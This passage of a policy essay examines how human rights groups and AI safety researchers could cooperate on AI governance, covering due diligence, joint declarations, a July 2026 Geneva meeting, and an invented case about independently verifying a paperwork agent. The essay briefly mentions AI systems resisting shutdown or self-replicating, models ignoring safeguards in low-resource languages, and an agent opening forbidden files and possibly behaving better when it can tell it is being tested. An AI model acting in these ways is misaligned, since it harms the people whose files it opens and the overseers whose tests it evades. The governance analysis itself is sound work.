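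Due diligence would be especially useful for examining the safeguards themselves. For example, a company might scan users' conversations once its model can give serious help with biological weapons. Under the UN Guiding Principles, the company would also have to ask whom the scanning might harm, consult those people, reduce the harm, and give users a way to appeal if it wrongly bans them. A company concerned only with weapons would have no reason to take these steps.

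Company safety policies are weak because each company writes its own, judges whether it has complied and can usually change the policy when it becomes inconvenient. Better due diligence would not fix that without a law or an outside inspector.

There is also little practical guidance. In July 2026 the UN human rights office and Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy, started a project on due diligence in AI product design. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), the project focuses on products that companies make by adapting a general model, and a guide is due in early 2027. A start-up building a chatbot for benefit claimants could follow such a guide carefully and still not know whether the underlying model evades control. Participants in another session that day pointed out that start-ups often depend on large technology companies for their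 models, computing power and data.

### Joint calls and declarations

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, more than 200 public figures and over 70 organisations issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Three organisations that work on AI safety and governance, including the French Center for AI Safety, organised it. Mary Robinson, the former UN human rights chief, signed it, as did the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and some employees of leading laboratories. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, did not sign it.

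The call listed systematic human rights violations among the dangers of AI, alongside engineered pandemics and mass unemployment. It asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 but left them to decide where the lines should be. Leaving this open made the call easier to sign, but also harder to act on. In July 2026 human rights groups were still asking for a shared understanding of what a red line is.

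The October 2025 statement was more specific, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement of Shared Principles on AI* page lists some of the first signatories, including Hinton, Bengio, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Robinson is the only person named there who is best known for work on human rights and international justice. The statement has not led to a ban, but five months later a broader text repeated its central demand almost word for word.

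That text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), has 33 principles. It would ban AI systems designed to replicate themselves or resist shutdown, require companies to test chatbots for effects on users' mental health, give people power over their personal data, and make some executives criminally liable. By May 2026 its unusually diverse supporters included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, evangelical leaders, the consumer group Public Citizen, and several AI safety groups, among them PauseAI and ControlAI. Bannon and Rice signed again. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute known for her work on present harms, also signed.

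Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Access Now were not among the organisations. They may have declined or never been asked, but the declaration's text gives them some reasons to hesitate. It defends liberty, privacy and free speech but does not mention discrimination or human rights by name. Some of human rights organisations' best-known work on AI concerns discrimination, a subject on which American conservatives and progressives disagree sharply. Leaving discrimination out may therefore have helped to make the coalition broad, though the declaration does not explain the omission.

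Another principle would hold AI systems that act as therapists or lawyers to professional duties, including the duty to report certain dangers to the authorities. A group that opposes scanning private conversations might find this hard to accept. One signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, added a note that the provisions on liability and competition would need more work. Reservations like these are common in incompletely theorized agreements.

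The declaration has had financial backing. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute was spending $8 million on advertising to voters in five American states. The institute's *New Poll* (2026) found that more than eight in ten of 1,004 likely voters supported human oversight of AI. The poll is weak evidence of how people would vote, because the institute chose the questions and had an interest in the answers, and respondents had to choose between pairs of opposing statements. No law can yet be traced to the declaration.

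### Geneva, July 2026

Human rights organisations were much better represented in Geneva. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance drew about 2,200 participants from more than 100 countries. On 8 July, the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors, co-hosted a meeting on the same subject at the Palais des Nations. Of the 180 people who attended, 70 came from civil society, 39 from foundations and standards bodies, 24 from universities, 19 from governments, 17 from industry and 11 from think tanks. The published breakdown does not show how many worked on AI safety.

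Participants asked for several things that safety researchers also want, including agreed red lines and a duty on developers to keep their systems controllable. They also asked for things that safety researchers request less often, such as remedies for people harmed by AI and training for the judges who would have to provide those remedies.

The session on red lines showed that people still use the phrase to mean different things. Participants wanted to derive the lines from human rights law and the experience of affected communities. They thought that scale could make a use of AI unacceptable, as when surveillance covers a whole population. A safety researcher is more likely to draw the line at an ability, such as self-replication, which could be dangerous even in a single system. A treaty could include both kinds of line, but negotiators would have to write two sets of rules.

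Participants also urged governments to act on documented harms instead of waiting for scientific consensus. This is compatible with the superintelligence statement, which calls for a ban on development until there is a consensus that it is safe. Under both proposals, scientific disagreement would not be an excuse for letting companies carry on.

One session dealt with AI safety directly. A network of researchers from the global South is preparing its own safety report for the 2027 AI summit in Switzerland. The organisers argued that safety research has concentrated on what frontier models can do and neglected the conditions in which people use them. For example, it is much easier to get a model to ignore its safeguards in a language with little training data. Safety researchers can measure this technical failure, which leaves speakers of those languages less well protected.

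The immediate results were modest: the planned guide on due diligence, the safety report and a proposal to connect citizens' assemblies to the UN dialogue. Participants complained that international AI governance had created places to talk without showing how contributions affected the outcome. The same criticism could apply to the convening until governments adopt some of what participants asked for.

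### One measure in detail: independent verification

Türk's letter and the Pro-Human AI Declaration both call for outside checks on AI companies' systems, so verification is a good test of whether the two communities could agree on details.

In an invented case, a company wants to sell an AI agent that handles paperwork for employment offices. It is running a trial in one city, where the agent completes 50,000 tasks a month. The agent must not open confidential files it does not need.

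A safety researcher would want access to the model. She would run it many times, with and without its safeguards, and study the training records to see whether the company had rewarded it for finishing quickly. A human rights investigator would want the records of the trial, the contract, any complaints, and a way to contact jobseekers.

The researcher gives the agent 1,000 test tasks, and it never opens a forbidden file. But a clean result cannot show that the true rate is zero. As a rule of thumb, the rate could still be as high as three divided by the number of tests:

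3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3 per cent

At that rate, the agent would open up to 150 forbidden files a month in the trial. The records show that it opened 100, a rate of 0.2 per cent. A test of 1,000 tasks would miss a fault that rare about one time in seven. The agent might also behave better when it can tell it is being tested.

The researcher and the investigator each need something that the other would have requested. With the records, the researcher can find out what the 100 cases had in common and design a better test. The investigator can identify the people whose files the agent opened and ask the company to notify them. She would also want the test results, because they show whether the company had any warning.

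A joint design could therefore contain:

- an inspectorate that companies pay for through a levy but do not choose;
- access to models, training records and records of use, both before and after release;
- a complaints office whose cases can trigger new tests;
- published findings, with an outside reviewer to decide which dangerous details to withhold;
- the power to stop a release, and to order a company to inform and compensate the people it has harmed.

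Inspectors would see usage records without names unless they needed to contact someone. This would reduce the conflict between oversight and privacy but not remove it.

The safety researcher and the investigator would still disagree about which systems to inspect first. An inspectorate with 60 staff could examine a handful of frontier laboratories closely or briefly visit hundreds of public offices that use simpler systems. The safety researcher would choose the laboratories, while the investigator might choose the offices, where another risk model like the Dutch one could be in use. A law could reserve part of the budget for each, but someone would still have to decide the split.

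They might also disagree about what justifies stopping a release. The researcher might want to act on a worrying test result before anyone had been harmed, while the investigator might insist on criteria clear enough for a court to review. Supporters of a moratorium could object to the scheme itself, because an inspector's certificate would make it look acceptable to build systems they think nobody should build. Despite these disagreements, the two sides could still campaign for the inspectorate if they agreed on its powers and budget in advance instead of simply endorsing "independent oversight".

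### What each option would cost a small organisation

There appear to be no published figures on how much staff time this work takes at small human rights groups. The table gives rough estimates for a group with ten staff who each work 220 days a year, or 2,200 days in total.

| Option | What it involves | Days a year | Share of staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing a joint call | Reading the text and consulting the board | 5 | 0.2% |
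| Watching brief | One person follows the subject for half a day a week | 23 | 1% |
| Joint work on one measure | Half a post | 110 | 5% |
| Full programme | Two posts, plus paid technical help | 440 | 20% |

Prunkl and Whittlestone's questions and Kasirzadeh's account of accumulated harm fit within a watching brief, because they mostly affect how a group chooses and describes cases it would take anyway. Joining an agreement on measures can take as little as a signature, but a group that wants to influence the wording would need closer to half a staff post. Research on shared problems usually requires technical skills that a small group would have to hire. Advising companies on due diligence could become a recurring expense, because companies would ask again with every new model and might not pay for the group's time.

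The cheapest option has drawbacks the table omits. A group that signs a declaration alongside Steve Bannon may have to explain itself to its members and donors. Monitoring developments can also be wasted effort if the person doing it has no authority to propose a change of course.

Groups could lower the cost by sharing a specialist. If five organisations of this size employed one jointly, each would pay for 44 days of her time a year, equal to 2 per cent of its own staff time. She could read the technical reports for all of them and help to draft a common position on verification. They would have to agree beforehand whose cases she takes first when several need her in the same week.
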